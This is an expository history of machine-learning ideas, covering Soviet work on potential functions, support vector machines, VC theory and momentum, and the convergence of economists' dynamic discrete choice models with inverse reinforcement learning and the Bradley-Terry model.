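Much of the work came from the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, later renamed the Institute of Control Sciences. Mark Aizerman's laboratory was the first there to study pattern recognition. Gammerman and Vovk recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis’s Bibliography* (2015) that the director, Vadim Trapeznikov, encouraged rivalry between laboratories and let Aleksandr Lerner's group study the same subject to balance Aizerman's. In 1962 Lerner's laboratory paired Vladimir Vapnik, a new doctoral student, with Alexey Chervonenkis, an engineer. People at the institute said that Chervonenkis proved what Vapnik invented.

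Most of their seniors were new to the subject too. Fradkov and Polyak write in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR* that most leading Soviet control theorists changed direction completely in the early 1960s, when cybernetics was in fashion. Kirtchik describes how Soviet journals and newspapers had attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience" only ten years earlier.

Vladimir Yakubovich founded a Laboratory of Theoretical Cybernetics in Leningrad in 1959. He treated each training example as an inequality that the weights must satisfy. If the current weights violate the inequality, the program can project them onto the boundary of the allowed region. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. This is Kaczmarz's projection method applied to inequalities instead of equations. In 1963 Yakubovich showed that perceptron training can finish after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff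 had published a better-known theorem showing this in the United States a year earlier. The Leningrad group used its methods to analyse aerial photographs and to distinguish very similar handwriting in criminal cases.

Alexey Ivakhnenko built models with many layers in Kyiv from the mid-1960s. His *group method of data handling* starts by fitting many small formulas, each a quadratic in two of the inputs. It tests them on data held back from the fitting, keeps the best, and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. Since each layer can double the highest power in the formula, three layers can represent an eighth power. The method stops adding layers when the error on the held-back data no longer falls.

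Ivakhnenko had learning models with several layers long before anyone spoke of deep learning, and in 1971 he described one with eight layers in an American engineering journal. But his method fits each layer once and then leaves it fixed, whereas backpropagation adjusts every layer to reduce the final error. Western engineers used the method for forecasting under its own name, and an American book on it appeared in 1984. Neural network researchers rarely mentioned it until Schmidhuber argued that Ivakhnenko deserved credit.

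### Potential functions as a kernel method

Suppose a program has to classify points on a line, and the training examples are −1, 0 and 1, labeled +, − and +. No single cut separates the positive points from the negative one. Adding each point's square as a second coordinate makes a cut possible, because the squares are 1, 0 and 1, and a threshold of one half separates them.

A kernel gives the benefit of such extra coordinates without computing them. Take

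K(x, z) = (1 + xz)² = 1 + 2xz + x²z²

This is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add) of the lists (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·z, z²), so the program can compare two points in three dimensions with one short calculation in one dimension. The amount of work avoided grows quickly with larger inputs and higher powers. If each input has 100 numbers and the power is 5 instead of 2, the larger space has about 97 million dimensions, but computing the kernel still takes only one inner product of 100 terms and a fifth power.

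In the method of *potential functions*, the program builds a function f(x) that starts at zero. It predicts + where f is positive and − where f is negative, and a value of zero counts as a mistake. Whenever it gets an example z wrong, it adds K(x, z) to f if the right label is + and subtracts it if the right label is −. Training on the three points, taken in order and repeated, needs five corrections.

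| Example | Label | Value of f there | Correction | New f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | + | 0 | add (1 − x)² | x² − 2x + 1 |
| 0 | − | 1 | subtract 1 | x² − 2x |
| 1 | + | −1 | add (1 + x)² | 2x² + 1 |
| 0 | − | 1 | subtract 1 | 2x² |
| 0 | − | 0 | subtract 1 | 2x² − 1 |

The final function is 1 at both positive points and −1 at the negative one. The program has learned a curved rule without storing a square as a separate input.

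Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the method converges after a finite number of steps if a suitable function exists, and showed that Rosenblatt's perceptron is a special case. They pictured each example as an electric charge surrounded by a potential that fades with distance. This picture fits Emmanuil Braverman's earlier "compactness hypothesis", that examples of one class lie close together. According to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Emmanuil M. Braverman*, the hypothesis was hotly debated in 1961 and 1962.

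Researchers now call this algorithm the kernel perceptron. James Mercer had already shown in 1909 how to expand a broad class of kernels into products of this kind. The Moscow group's contribution was to use kernels for learning.

### From the generalised portrait to the support vector machine

Lerner's laboratory looked for the best boundary between classes. In 1963, Vapnik and Lerner proposed describing each class by a *generalised portrait*, a vector whose inner product with an example is high if the example belongs to the class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *On a Class of Perceptrons* (1964) defined this precisely as the vector that maximises the score of the class's lowest-scoring member, among all unit-length vectors that score every member of the class above every outsider.

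They proved that the best portrait is a weighted sum of a few training examples, those exactly at the threshold. These are the forerunners of today's *support vectors*. The procedure also used the data only through the inner products of pairs of examples. According to Gammerman and Vovk, this was because the institute had only analogue computers, and the easiest way to enter data was to work out the inner products by hand or on a calculator and set the machine's resistors to match. This form of the method lost much of its appeal when digital computers arrived in 1964.

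This was the form that a kernel needs. If a procedure uses only inner products, replacing each one with K(x, z) makes it draw its boundary in the larger space. By 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis were recommending that users add features and build the boundary in the resulting space, but they computed the features one by one. Aizerman's laboratory, in the same institute, had by then been publishing on kernels for ten years.

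Fradkov (2020), in *Early History of Machine Learning*, points to another inventor, Boris Kozinets, who worked in Yakubovich's laboratory in Leningrad. In 1964 Kozinets published an algorithm that takes examples one at a time and converges to the boundary with the widest gap. In its simplest form, for boundaries through the origin, the program first reverses the sign of every negative example and sets the weights to one of the resulting points. When another point is on the wrong side, the program draws a line segment from the weights to that point and moves the weights to the place on the segment nearest the origin.

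A two-point example shows how Kozinets's program differs from the portrait of 1964. Suppose (1, 0) belongs to the class and (0, 1) does not. The best portrait is (1, 0) with a threshold of 1, so its boundary passes through the class's only member. Kozinets's program starts at (1, 0), processes the outside point as its reverse, (0, −1), and moves to (0.5, −0.5). Its boundary is the diagonal y = x, which is equally far from both original points.

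Chervonenkis (2013), in *Early History of Support Vector Machines*, dated many of the ideas behind that method to his and Vapnik's work from 1962. He was right about the support vectors and the inner products, but the idea of separating two classes by the widest gap came later in their work. In 1968 they published a more general "portrait" method that includes it as a special case, and they first presented it as a method of its own in 1973. If Fradkov's description is correct, Kozinets already had it in 1964. Physicists reached it separately in the 1980s, when Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard in Paris published *minover*, an algorithm for networks that store patterns.

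Researchers at Bell Labs in New Jersey combined these ideas. Isabelle Guyon had compared neural networks with kernel methods, including potential functions, for her doctorate in Paris in 1989, and had noticed the physicists' algorithm. Vapnik moved to the United States in 1990 (Institute of Control Sciences, *Vladimir N. Vapnik*) and shared an office with her. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple left for Berkeley. Once it worked with a straight boundary, Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, but Guyon proposed using the kernel from the potential function method instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the method's inventors had belonged to the competing team in Moscow, but Boser tried it anyway.

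The three published this method, the *support vector machine*, in 1992, and in 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it to classes that overlap. By 2019 the 1995 paper had more than 22,000 citations in the Scopus database, according to Fradkov. The programmers knew where the method came from. *Support Vector Machine Software*, a page on the website of Léon Bottou, who worked with them, traces Boser's program to ideas in Vapnik's 1982 book. It also explains that Bottou called his own version GP2, for "Generalized Portrait version 2".

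The support vector machine therefore came largely from Soviet work. Guyon brought the kernel to Bell Labs, having read about it in Paris, and Vapnik brought the maximum-margin boundary. The inventors of the support vector machine combined the two, which nobody in Moscow had done in more than 25 years.

### How many examples does a learner need?

A rule that classifies all its training examples correctly may still do badly on new ones, because the program picked it for getting those examples right. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads ten times in a row, but if 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one will come up heads every time.

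Vapnik and Chervonenkis brought statistics into their work in March 1963. Suppose there are N possible rules and l training examples. A rule whose true error rate is above κ has a chance of at most (1 − κ)ˡ of getting every example right. The chance that at least one such rule does so is at most N times this. To keep that chance below η, it is enough to have

l ≥ (log N − log η) / κ

With an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the learner needs 100 examples for 1,000 rules and 169 for a million.

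Many of their colleagues thought the N was unnecessary. They argued that a bad rule is unlikely to pass the test, and that this must also hold for the rule the program chooses. Chervonenkis answered that searching for the rule that fits best is like going to a venereal clinic in Moscow. A stranger in the city is very unlikely to have syphilis, but this doesn't hold for a stranger at the clinic.

The formula is useless for straight-line boundaries, because there are infinitely many of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted the different ways the rules can label a given set of points. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A single cut on a line, with either side positive, can label two points in all four ways but cannot give three points the labels +, −, +, so its VC dimension is 2. The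 kernel (1 + xz)² raises this to 3, since a quadratic can label three points in any way but can't produce +, −, +, − on four.

If the dimension is a finite number h, the rules can label l points in at most

C(l, 0) + C(l, 1) + … + C(l, h)

ways, where C(l, j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of l. This is the Sauer lemma. For a single cut and ten points, the limit is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, compared with 1,024 conceivable labellings. The true number is only 20, so the lemma can be generous. What matters is that the limit grows like a power of l, while the chance that a bad rule survives shrinks exponentially. With the number of labellings in place of N, and different constants, the guarantee works for infinitely many rules.

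Vapnik and Chervonenkis's main theorem concerns *uniform convergence*. The ordinary law of large numbers says that the error rate of one fixed rule on the examples approaches its true error rate. Uniform convergence means that this happens for all the rules at once, so the program can safely choose among them after seeing the data. They showed that a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence for any source of data. No such guarantee is possible if the dimension is infinite.

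They had these results by September 1966, but Soviet mathematicians were not interested in the work. The Academy of Sciences' journal printed only papers that a member presented, and the pair hoped that Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, would present theirs. Kolmogorov passed the manuscript to Boris Gnedenko. After hearing nothing for a long time, the pair traced it to Gnedenko, who told them that it was not statistics, because statistics was what he, Kolmogorov and their students did. Trapeznikov presented the paper instead. The pair changed only two lines before it appeared in 1968, replacing the presenter's name and changing the subject from "Probability theory" to "Cybernetics".

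The American probabilist Richard Dudley reviewed the announcement favourably in 1969, and Vapnik later said the review helped get permission to publish the full proofs in 1971. Dudley built on the theory during the 1970s. Western probability theorists therefore took up the work within about ten years, sooner than computer scientists did.

In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, published *A Theory of the Learnable*. He required a learner to reach a low error rate with high probability, the same two conditions that κ and η express in the Moscow formula. He also required a reasonable computing time, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory did not cover. He came to the question from computational complexity, probably without knowing their work. In 1986 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth connected the two theories. They showed that a limited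 number of examples can be enough, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Their use of the phrase "Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension" is the earliest that Gammerman and Vovk found.

### Who discovered the Sauer lemma?

Textbooks often credit the lemma to three independent sources: Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, Norbert Sauer in 1972 and Saharon Shelah in 1972. Bottou's web page *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* identifies a possible link between them.

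Sauer, a mathematician in Calgary, gave only one reason for studying the problem, which was that Paul Erdős had "transmitted" it to him in Nice. Erdős travelled constantly and passed problems between mathematicians. The mention of Nice suggests the international congress held there in September 1970, but the journal had already received Sauer's paper in February of that year. When Bottou wrote to him, Sauer recalled that Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary and that he had found a proof within a few weeks. He did not remember where Erdős had got the question.

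The 1968 announcement stated a slightly weaker form of the lemma without proof, and Dudley's review drew attention to it. Bottou's *In hindsight* suggests that the announcement and the review reached eminent mathematicians and, through them, their collaborators, though he says this "cannot be established with certainty". Gammerman and Vovk also think it likely that Sauer and Shelah's side learned of the statement as a conjecture through Dudley's reviews.

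The evidence that Sauer worked independently is strongest for his proof. The Moscow proof was not in print when he submitted his own, and he obtained the best possible bound, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis did not give until their 1974 book. But the question may have come from Moscow, in which case Sauer started with part of the discovery, the idea that the statement might be true, even if he did not know its source.

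It is harder to trace how Shelah arrived at the lemma. He worked in mathematical logic and had his own use for the result. According to a story Sauer passed on, Shelah asked Micha Perles to prove the lemma, Perles did, both men forgot, and Shelah then asked him again. If the story is true, Erdős could have picked up the question in Israel, where Shelah and Perles worked, without anyone there having read the Moscow paper, but the dates don't show whether he did.

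The exact count for straight boundaries was much older. The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli worked it out in the early 1850s for boundaries through the origin, but his memoir wasn't published in full until 1901. In 1965 Thomas Cover pointed out that Schläfli's method also works for boundaries that need not pass through the origin. For ten points on a line, Cover's formula gives the 20 labellings mentioned above.

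### Tsypkin, Bregman and Polyak

Yakov Tsypkin, at the same Moscow institute, noticed that many learning rules were versions of one procedure. Write Q(x, w) for the loss on example x with weights w. The aim is to minimise its average over all the examples that might occur, which the program cannot compute. Instead it takes one example at a time and moves against the gradient for that example:

new w = w − γₙ · (gradient of Q at the nth example)

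Choosing Q as half the squared error gives Widrow and Hoff's least-mean-squares rule, and other choices give the perceptron and the potential function method. The step sizes γₙ must add up to infinity, so that the weights can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise dies out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both conditions. When the program estimates a single number from readings that alternate between 5 and 6, these steps produce the running average: 5, 5.5, 5.33, 5.5, …. With Widrow and Hoff's fixed steps, the estimate never settles and keeps moving up and down with the readings.

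Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had published these conditions in the United States in 1951, so Tsypkin was partly bringing ideas from American statistics into Soviet control theory. His own contribution, from 1966, was to unite separate learning methods in one framework. The procedure is now called stochastic gradient descent.

Lev Bregman was 23 and working in Leningrad on a problem in city planning when he devised a way to find a point that lies in several convex sets at once. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) His method projects the current guess onto each set in turn, as Kaczmarz's does for the special case of lines and planes. He then replaced ordinary distance with a more flexible measure. For a smooth, strictly convex function f,

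D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − f′(y) · (x − y)

D is the gap at x between the curve of f and its tangent at y. When f(x) = x², D is the squared distance (x − y)². When f(x) = x · log x, summing D over a probability distribution gives the measure of difference that appeared in the formula for free energy. One proof about D therefore covers algorithms that measure error in different ways.

Bregman published the full framework in 1967. Yair Censor and Arnold Lent, who worked on image reconstruction, took it up in 1981, and it later spread to clustering and other parts of machine learning. Fradkov found that by October 2019 Scopus listed more than 700 papers whose titles included a technical term bearing Bregman's name.

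Boris Polyak's best-known method concerns the speed of gradient descent. If the loss is 50·w₁² + ½·w₂², it forms a valley that is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. The step size has to be small or the first weight will overshoot by more each time, and small steps make slow progress on the second weight. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, added a fraction β of the previous move:

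new w = w − α · gradient + β · (w − previous w)

The moves across the valley partly cancel, while the moves along it build up, as they would for a heavy ball rolling downhill. Starting from (1, 1) with well-chosen settings, plain gradient descent takes about 350 steps to bring both weights below 0.001, compared with about 60 when Polyak's extra term is added.

Neural network researchers call this *momentum*. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same formula in their 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation and did not cite Polyak, so they may have reinvented it. A widely read 2013 paper on momentum in deep learning, co-written by Hinton, did cite Polyak.

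Fradkov reports that 300 of the roughly 320 citations of Polyak's *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods* came in the five years before his 2020 article. He does not name the database for this count, though he uses Scopus for his others. Other totals are much higher. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematics, listed 1,817 papers citing Polyak by 2025, and the literature site SciSpace shows about 3,100 citations of the paper. Neither breaks its total down by year, so Fradkov's proportion remains unconfirmed. It is probably too high, because citation databases cover older papers poorly, especially Soviet ones. A late rise in citations is still plausible, since the best-known citing papers shown on SciSpace are about deep learning.

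Citations are a poor measure of use, because people who learned momentum from a textbook or a software manual had no reason to look up a paper from 1964. Specialists in optimisation kept up with Polyak's work. *On some works of Boris Teodorovich Polyak* (Ablaev, Beznosikov and colleagues, 2024) reviews that work and the methods that grew out of it.

### Did the West know?

People sometimes explain the late uptake of this work by the Iron Curtain. The publication dates do not support that for most of it.

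| Work | In Russian | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Yakubovich's result on finite training | 1963 | none by 2020 |
| Potential functions, first theoretical paper | 1964 | 1964 |
| Kozinets's widest-gap algorithm | 1964 | none known |
| Polyak's momentum method | 1964 | 1964 |
| Bregman's framework | 1967 | 1967 |
| Uniform convergence, announcement | 1968 | 1968 |
| Tsypkin's book on adaptation and learning | 1968 | 1971 |
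| Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer's book | 1970 | none |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis's book | 1974 | none (German in 1979) |

The main journals had regular English editions. *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*, where the Moscow institute published most of its work on learning, appeared in English as *Automation and Remote Control*, and the American Mathematical Society translated the 1968 announcement. The CIA also followed Soviet work in this field. Its report drew mainly on the open literature available on 1 May 1964, about a month before the first theoretical paper on potential functions.

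Language was a barrier for work published in university collections and untranslated books. Kozinets's algorithm appeared in a Leningrad volume on computing, which few people abroad probably saw. Vojtěch Franc and Václav Hlaváč, in Prague, adapted it for support vector machines in 2003, after others had solved the same problem.

Potential functions were certainly known abroad. *From the United States to the Soviet Union and Back Again* (2018), a conference abstract, states that American and European scientists quickly recognised and adopted the method, but it names no adopters. The claim has some support, since William Meisel published an article on potential functions in an American computing journal in 1969 and Guyon was still testing the method in Paris twenty years later. This is good evidence that researchers abroad knew of the method, but weaker evidence that they used it widely. A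 kernel method may need an inner product for every pair of examples, or half a million for a thousand examples, which was a heavy load for 1960s computers.

A shared language did not bring the ideas together either. Vapnik and Chervonenkis could have walked over to Aizerman's laboratory and asked about kernels. Chervonenkis, who preferred inventing to reading, later rediscovered a kernel for comparing strings of letters, which researchers in Britain and the United States had already published. He also devised a statistical method for regression, then found it in the work of David MacKay, the British researcher who had helped to revive Gallager's codes. He eventually traced the method to a 1970 paper in Russian.

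## Which ideas about decisions and preferences were found separately in control, economics and AI?

The best-documented case is inferring what someone wants from what they do. A control theorist posed this problem in 1964, economists had a working statistical method by 1987, and AI researchers took it up around 2000 and arrived at the same formulas as the economists. The model that turns people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a training signal first appeared in a 1929 article on chess tournaments. Several fields also found the same rule for weighing expert advice and the same way of improving a random decision rule.

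### One equation in three vocabularies

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which speech researchers and coding engineers used to find the best path, as a method for making decisions over time. A decision-maker is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to another state, often partly at random. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the largest expected total reward, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor β. Bellman's equation describes this total:

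V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β · average of V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the *value* of state s, the total reward expected from that state onward. Suppose β is 0.9, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with value 10, and another gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state with value 5. The first action's total is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the second's is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, so the first is better even though its immediate reward is smaller.

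Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which only changes the signs.

| Control theory | Economics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| control | choice | action |
| cost | utility or payoff | reward |
| control law | decision rule | policy |
| cost-to-go | value function | value function |

The terminology can also mislead readers. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) warn that "policy" usually means taxes and regulations to an economist.

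Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn by trial and error. Its best-known early algorithm is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it makes a correction:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [ r + β · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Each Q-learning update removes a fraction α of an error, as Widrow and Hoff's rule does. John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the estimates converge if the program keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink as Robbins and Monro required. Rawat and Rust describe Q-learning as a random version of the simplest way to solve Bellman's equation, which is to put a guess into the right-hand side, compute a better guess and repeat.

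Watkins based Q-learning on Bellman's work, so it was not an independent reinvention. Control theorists could already solve Bellman's equation when they knew how likely each action was to lead to each state. Reinforcement learning added a way to learn from experience without knowing those probabilities.

### Kalman's inverse problem

In the 1964 article "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", Rudolf Kalman started with a control law and asked whether it was the best one for some cost function. This reversed the usual problem of finding the best control law for a given cost function.

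Take a system that drifts away from its target, where x is its distance from the target and u is the engineer's control:

dx/dt = x + u

The engineer uses the law u = −k · x, and any k above 1 brings the system back to the target. Suppose the cost is q · x² + u², added up over time, where q is a positive number that weighs accuracy against effort. The best law then has

k = 1 + √(1 + q)

An engineer who uses k = 3 is therefore acting as if q were 3. But the formula always gives a k above 2, so k = 1.5 stabilises the system without minimising any cost of this kind.

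Kalman found a necessary and sufficient condition for a controller of a linear system to be optimal for some quadratic cost. Researchers still use this condition. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), for example, describes how to learn a controller from examples while requiring that it be optimal for some cost.

Kalman had an exact test of whether behaviour serves any goal of a given type. Neither economists nor AI researchers started with such a test. But he assumed the control law was known exactly, and had no way to handle noisy records of what someone did. Economists do not seem to have started from his article. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, observe that economists today remember him mainly for the Kalman filter.

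### Rust's bus engines

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided which buses should get a replacement engine. Rust had the mileage records and wanted to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal.

Bellman's equation normally gives one best action for each state, so it predicts that Zurcher would treat any two engines with the same mileage alike. Real records are never that consistent. Rust assumed that Zurcher also knew things missing from the records, such as an odd noise from an engine, and represented them by adding a random *shock* to the value of each option. Zurcher sees the shocks and always picks the best option, but his choices look random to an economist who cannot see the shocks.

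Daniel McFadden had already used shocks of this kind to study single choices. If they follow the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random numbers, the choice probabilities have a simple formula. Rust extended this to sequences of choices:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the possible actions, log is the natural logarithm, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus β times the average value of the next state, as before. The first formula is a smoothed version of the maximum in Bellman's equation. If two actions have values 1 and 0, V = log(e + 1), or about 1.31. The better action then has probability exp(1 − 1.31), or about 0.73, and the worse action has probability 0.27. Machine learning researchers call this way of turning values into probabilities the *softmax*.

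Rust's program estimates the costs by starting with a guess, solving the smoothed Bellman equation, calculating how probable the recorded decisions would be, and adjusting the guess to make them more probable. Solving the equation again for every guess takes a lot of computation. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut: estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then use them to calculate the differences in value.

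### The same problem in AI

Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) brought the problem into AI, where it became known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Demonstrating a task is often easier than writing down a reward for it. Good driving, for example, is hard to specify in numbers but easy to record.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A key issue in the paper is that the answer is ambiguous, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. Russell and Ng chose the reward that most clearly separated the observed policy from the alternatives.

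Brian Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with the ambiguity differently in 2008. They described behaviour by a few totals, such as the miles a taxi driver covers on motorways. Among the policies that match the driver's average totals, they chose the most random, because this adds the fewest assumptions to the data. They measured randomness by *entropy*, which for a single choice is −Σ P · log P.

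The 2008 method counted the entropy of whole journeys, including randomness from the environment rather than the driver. Rawat and Rust explain that this makes the inferred policy too risk-seeking whenever actions have uncertain results. In 2010 Ziebart's group corrected this with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the choices. The solution to the corrected problem consists of Rust's two formulas.

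The earlier example shows how two different assumptions lead to the same numbers. A person who picks the action worth 1 with probability 0.73 earns 0.73 on average. Adding the entropy of that choice, 0.58, gives 1.31, and no other probability gives a higher total. In Rust's version, 1.31 is the average value of the better option once the shocks are included.

### When the two models coincide

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent under these conditions:

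- Both have the same finite set of actions, the same rewards, the same β and the same chances of moving between states.
- The economists' shocks are added to the rewards. They are independent across actions and time, and follow a Gumbel distribution with a mean of zero and a scale of one.
- The entropy in the other model has a weight of one, to match the scale of the shocks.

The two models then give the same values and the same choice probabilities, so behavioural data cannot distinguish them. The zero mean is only a convenience, because any other mean shifts all the values equally and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

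The shape and independence of the shocks matter more. If an engine that makes an odd noise this month is likely to make it next month, the shocks are not independent and the two formulas no longer hold. The economists' framework still covers that case, although the computation is much harder. *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (2015) proves that the economists' models include maximum entropy learning as a special case.

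Rust and Ziebart used the same formula but not quite the same algorithm. Rust maximised the probability of the data and usually solved the inner equation by Newton's method, while Ziebart adjusted the reward until the model's average totals matched the expert's. Kalman's work shares only the general idea with theirs.

In Rust's model, Zurcher always makes the best choice and only looks random to an outside observer, whereas the maximum entropy model adds a reward for randomness itself. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about entropy. This is a fair objection to maximum entropy as a theory of human behaviour, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants a robot to drive like an expert.

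Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues state in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that the two fields developed their methods independently. The different derivations support this claim, since Rust started from McFadden's shocks and Ziebart from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. It is harder to say that the fields came to the problem itself independently. Russell mentions in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that economists had studied it since the late 1970s as "structural estimation of Markov decision processes", a phrase few AI researchers would think to search for.

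### What behaviour cannot reveal

Economists knew more than AI researchers about when the data cannot determine a reward. Rearranging Rust's second formula shows that choices reveal only differences in value:

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Values of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as values of 1 and 0. A problem with ten states and three actions has thirty rewards to find but only twenty free choice probabilities, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Finding all the rewards therefore requires ten more facts from another source.

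This ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a walker turns left at a junction 73% of the time. The walker may value a café on the left at 1, or may simply enjoy turning left. Both explanations fit the data. But if the café moves to the right-hand path, the first explanation predicts that the walker will turn right 73% of the time, and the second predicts no change.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar set out in 2002 what an economist has to assume to get a unique answer. An economist who knows the chances of moving between states and the factor β needs to know only the reward for one action in every state. Later researchers call this an *anchor action*. For example, a reader of a serial novel can always stop reading, so an economist might set the reward for stopping at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour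 perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new situation.

AI researchers knew about the problem. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that a family of changes to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000) treated the ambiguity as a central problem. But they mostly wanted a policy that worked, and any of the equivalent rewards would produce one as long as the environment stayed the same. Economists wanted to predict what people would do after a change, such as a new tax, so they had to work out which rewards would still be right.

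The issue became practical for AI when robots had to cope with new conditions. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a reward that depended on the original conditions, and it failed completely. Their own method separated the reward from those conditions, and the robot could use that reward to learn a new way of crawling. Their proof that this separation works assumes that the result of each action is fully predictable and that the reward depends only on the state, assumptions that seldom hold for economic choices. *Deep PQR* (2020) used anchor actions instead, bringing the economists' solution into inverse reinforcement learning.

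### How the two literatures met

Researchers kept discovering the connection after the 2015 proof. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) brought Hotz and Miller's shortcut into AI, 24 years after it was published. Their method ran up to five times as fast as maximum entropy learning on standard tests, with equally good rewards. In 2021, Sanghvi and colleagues still presented "previously unknown connections" between the fields' methods. Rawat and Rust found a 2024 paper that independently derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks, rediscovering Rust's approach 37 years later.

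Recent work treats the two fields as one. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proposes a single method for both and tests it on the bus engine problem of Rust, who also co-wrote the 2026 survey. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds valid measures of statistical uncertainty for flexible models, which economists expect but AI researchers had often done without.

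AI researchers had methods that worked at a much larger scale. Economists' classical programs solve equations for every state, which is impossible when there are millions. A Google Maps project inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have now started to borrow from AI too. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt used a reinforcement learning algorithm to estimate economic models without first estimating how the states change.

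### From chess tournaments to chatbots

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician famous for his work on set theory, wanted to rank chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player i a positive strength πᵢ and assumed that

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose A beat B in three games out of four and B beat C in two out of three, but A and C never met. With the best-fitting strengths, the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C. Multiplying these gives odds of 6 to 1 that A beats C, a probability of about 86%.

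Zermelo also described a way to compute the strengths. The program starts with any guess and repeatedly replaces each player's strength by

wins / Σ [ games against j / (own strength + strength of j) ]

where the sum runs over the player's opponents. For A and B alone, starting from strengths of 1 and 1, the first round gives A 3 / (4/2) = 1.5 and B 1 / (4/2) = 0.5. A's chance of beating B is then 1.5 / 2 = 75%, which matches the results.

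The American statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this an independent rediscovery. So does *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), which credits Zermelo with both the model and the algorithm. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) says instead that Bradley and Terry "formalized" what Zermelo had introduced. That understates Zermelo's work, because he already had the exact formula and a procedure for fitting it to data. (Most sources date his article to 1929, but Hamilton and colleagues give 1928.)

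Hamilton and colleagues report that research on paired comparisons made little progress for almost a quarter of a century after Zermelo, then became an active field in the 1950s, when Bradley and Terry published the same formula. Psychologists took up the subject, and in 1959 Duncan Luce extended the formula from two options to any number, which again gives the softmax. If λ is the logarithm of a strength, a player with λ = 1 beats a player with λ = 0 with probability 0.73, just as Zurcher picks the better of two options. In the 1960s several authors also derived the formula from random shocks with an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. The statistician Robert Henery derived the model from maximum entropy in 1986, and another statistician, Harry Joe, did the same in 1988, apparently without knowing of Henery's paper.

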